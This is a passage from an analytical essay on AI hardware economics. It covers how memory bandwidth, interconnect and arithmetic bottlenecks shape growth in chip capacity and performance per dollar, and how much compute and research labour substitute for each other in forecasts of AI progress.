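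*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, explains that the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once if each has 262,000 tokens of context in its cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the combined capacity of all AI chips sold so far grew 4.6-fold, with a 90 per cent range of 4.2 to 5.1. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips provide about 73 per cent of this capacity but 50 per cent of peak arithmetic.

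Arithmetic grew more slowly here, yet capacity grew more than 2.6-fold because a workload with such long contexts leaves much of the arithmetic idle. Capacity also grew faster than total memory bandwidth has on average, which a CES function of the raw inputs could not explain. Blackwell chips have other advantages, including support for 4-bit numbers and racks with 72 linked GPUs, and extra memory can raise the number of requests more than proportionally.

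The 4.6-fold figure comes from a model of the hardware. When Epoch AI tested the model against Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. The index also ignores software that mature chips have and new ones lack, and including it would change the comparison.

Growth from buying more chips can last only as long as budgets and factories keep growing. Heffernan cites an Epoch AI breakdown of the growth in training compute for leading models since 2018. The number of chips per cluster grew 1.7-fold a year, the length of training runs 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. Faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth, measured in logarithms. Training runs cannot keep getting 50 per cent longer every year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a faster surge in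 2023. If spending growth slows further, gains in computing power per dollar will account for more of the total growth.

Money can't buy an end to every shortage either, because more chips do not shorten the delay of a message between them.

### Progress per dollar

For a buyer who can choose the proportions, what matters is how much of each input a dollar buys. Let pᵢ be the price of one unit of input i, such as one gigabyte per second of bandwidth, and let B be the budget. If the program does its work in turn, the buyer gets the shortest running time by spending on each input in proportion to √(aᵢpᵢ). This yields

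runs per second = B ÷ (√(a₁p₁) + √(a₂p₂) + …)²

With this mix, each input's share of the budget equals its share of the running time. If dᵢ is the rate at which the price of input i falls, then

growth of output = growth of the budget + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …

Baumol's argument still holds in this form if σ is below 1, but the input that limits growth is now the one whose price falls most slowly. An input that barely improves on each chip doesn't hold back growth if it becomes cheap to make, but one that improves on every chip still can if its price rises just as fast.

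Suppose a buyer spends equal amounts on arithmetic and bandwidth at first. The amount of arithmetic a dollar buys then grows by 49 per cent a year, while the price of bandwidth stays the same. After ten years, arithmetic is 54 times as cheap, and the results depend on σ:

| σ | Performance per dollar after ten years | Ceiling | Bandwidth's share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0× | 2× | 98% |
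| 1/2 | 3.1× | 4× | 88% |
| 1 | 7.3× | none | 50% |
| 2 | 27× | none | 2% |

At σ = 1/2, free arithmetic would make a machine with fixed bandwidth twice as fast, because memory traffic would still take half of the original time. A buyer who can rebalance would also spend the arithmetic budget on bandwidth, which would double the speed again and raise the maximum speedup from 2x to 4x.

The 49 per cent is Epoch AI's estimate of annual growth in AI chips' performance per dollar since 2023, with a 90 per cent range of 36 to 66. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. The price of HBM per unit of bandwidth also rose, by about 16 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025. Together, these figures suggest bandwidth became about 1.7 times as expensive each year relative to a chip's peak performance.

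That comparison overstates the problem for buyers. Epoch AI uses the price of the whole chip, which includes its memory and NVIDIA's profit. Buyers paid $26,000 to $30,000 for an H100, while the HBM in even the newer B200 costs only about $2,900. If HBM doubled in price and NVIDIA passed on only the extra cost, the B200's price would rise by about $2,900, roughly a tenth of the price of an H100. Changes in profit margins can easily move the price by more than that.

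Epoch AI also measures performance as total processing performance, the arithmetic measure in the US export rules, which leaves out memory. By this measure, the H20 has about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, although it decodes faster for a single user. Epoch AI combines sales of the H100 and H200 and applies the H100's specifications to both, so its estimate misses the H200's improvement, which is entirely in memory. The estimate describes progress for training and prefill better than for decode, where the gain could be larger or smaller than estimated.

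### Can software and new designs keep closing the gap?

A better program changes the requirements aᵢ instead of the hardware. If programmers cut the amount of input i that a run needs at a rate hᵢ, the formula for sequential execution becomes

growth of output = s₁(g₁ + h₁) + s₂(g₂ + h₂) + …

A single improvement raises the level of output but does not change the long-run growth rate. In year 10 of the example, memory traffic takes 53 per cent of the time. Halving that traffic once would make the program 1.36 times as fast, a gain equal to about 15 months of growth at that point. To fully offset bandwidth's slower growth relative to arithmetic, programmers would have to cut traffic by 27 per cent every year, or halve it every 2.2 years.

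They have done that for some parts of the workload. For example, DeepSeek has repeatedly cut the size of the KV cache, though these cuts count as growth in effective compute only if the changed models do the same job equally well.

Other methods, such as quantisation, have less room left. Quantisation is already down to about 4 bits per weight. Gholami and colleagues say that pruning, which removes unneeded weights, can eliminate up to 30 per cent of a network's neurons, or up to 80 per cent of its weights if they can be removed from anywhere in the network. Pruning beyond that often ruins accuracy. They also cite a form of recomputation that cuts the memory for intermediate results in training up to fivefold for 20 per cent more arithmetic, but recomputation can at most eliminate that memory.

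New hardware designs can bring larger jumps. The start-up d-Matrix puts up to four layers of DRAM directly under its processor. HotHardware's *d-Matrix Claims 20x Bandwidth Density Over NVIDIA Rubin In New Chip* reports the company's claim of about 20 times the bandwidth per unit of area and 13.5 times less power per gigabyte moved. HBM connects to a processor along the edges of the die, where space is limited, while d-Matrix's design uses the whole surface. Each card holds only 32 gigabytes, about a ninth of Rubin's capacity, so a large model needs many cards and depends more on the links between them. The company doesn't seem to have demonstrated the chip live yet.

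HBM was such a change of design. After its introduction, bandwidth per stack grew about 1.5-fold every two years, compared with about threefold for arithmetic. If stacked designs follow the same path, they will postpone the slowdown by some years. In the ten-year example, a 20-fold increase in bandwidth would offset bandwidth's slower growth for about nine and a half years, unless communication became the limit first.

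Designers can also enlarge on-chip memory every generation, at the square-root rate described earlier. Otherwise, the gap will keep closing only if large improvements continue, and so far these have been few and irregular.

### What this means for forecasts of sudden jumps

A breakthrough in one input usually delivers less than its size suggests. The table takes the program from the ten-year example, in year 10, and makes one or more inputs ten times as fast:

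| Tenfold improvement in | In turn | Overlapped |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.1× | 1× |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.9× | 1.5× |
| Interconnect | 1.5× | 1× |
| Memory bandwidth and interconnect | 4.8× | 4.3× |
| All three | 10× | 10× |

Ten times the arithmetic would add very little output while memory and interconnect are in short supply. But a decade of faster growth in arithmetic also builds up capacity that the program can't yet use. Relieving the shortages of memory and interconnect lets the program use that capacity, which raises its speed by a factor of more than 4 with no change in peak FLOP/s.

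When memory capacity is the shortage, output can rise by more than the input does. Replacing one H100 with one H200, for example, raised output almost sevenfold for Llama 3 70B. In Epoch AI's model, a GB300 provides 8 times the agent capacity of an H200. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists higher figures from NVIDIA's own benchmarks, with 57.5 agents per GPU on the GB300 and 1.4 on the H200 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 41-fold difference. Every input and the software changed between the H200 and the GB300, so these figures don't show which shortage mattered most.

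Such leaps don't establish a new growth trend. Epoch AI's model predicts a gain of only about 2.2-fold from the GB300 to the next platform, Vera Rubin. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. This suggests slower growth than the 4.6-fold rise in total capacity.

More throughput lets companies run more agents, or run each one for longer, but how much this improves AI capabilities depends on other inputs such as data and research staff. Cunningham and colleagues model this for AI research. They estimate that progress could keep accelerating without any growth in computing hardware if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the current effect is 9 per cent and rising. They warn that the effect could shrink if computing power for experiments,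 or another complementary input, fails to keep up.

Whether computing power and research labour are complements depends on how researchers measure computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured computing power in FLOP, σ was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. When they used the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and so consistent with perfect complements.

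The same spending data can support both results because the prices moved in opposite directions. A FLOP became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, while an experiment at the scale of the largest models became more expensive. Labs spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that computing and researchers are substitutes if the price of computing fell, and complements if it rose. Whitfill and Wu have little direct evidence on research computing, so they assume it was always a third of training computing. That assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments, which makes the second estimate especially fragile.

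Hardware trends are ambiguous in the same way. Gholami and colleagues found that the memory of a single GPU doubled every two years, while the largest language models grew 410-fold every two years between 2018 and 2022. Memory capacity was growing quickly for anyone running a fixed model, but the fraction of the largest model of the day that fitted on one GPU was shrinking about 200-fold every two years.
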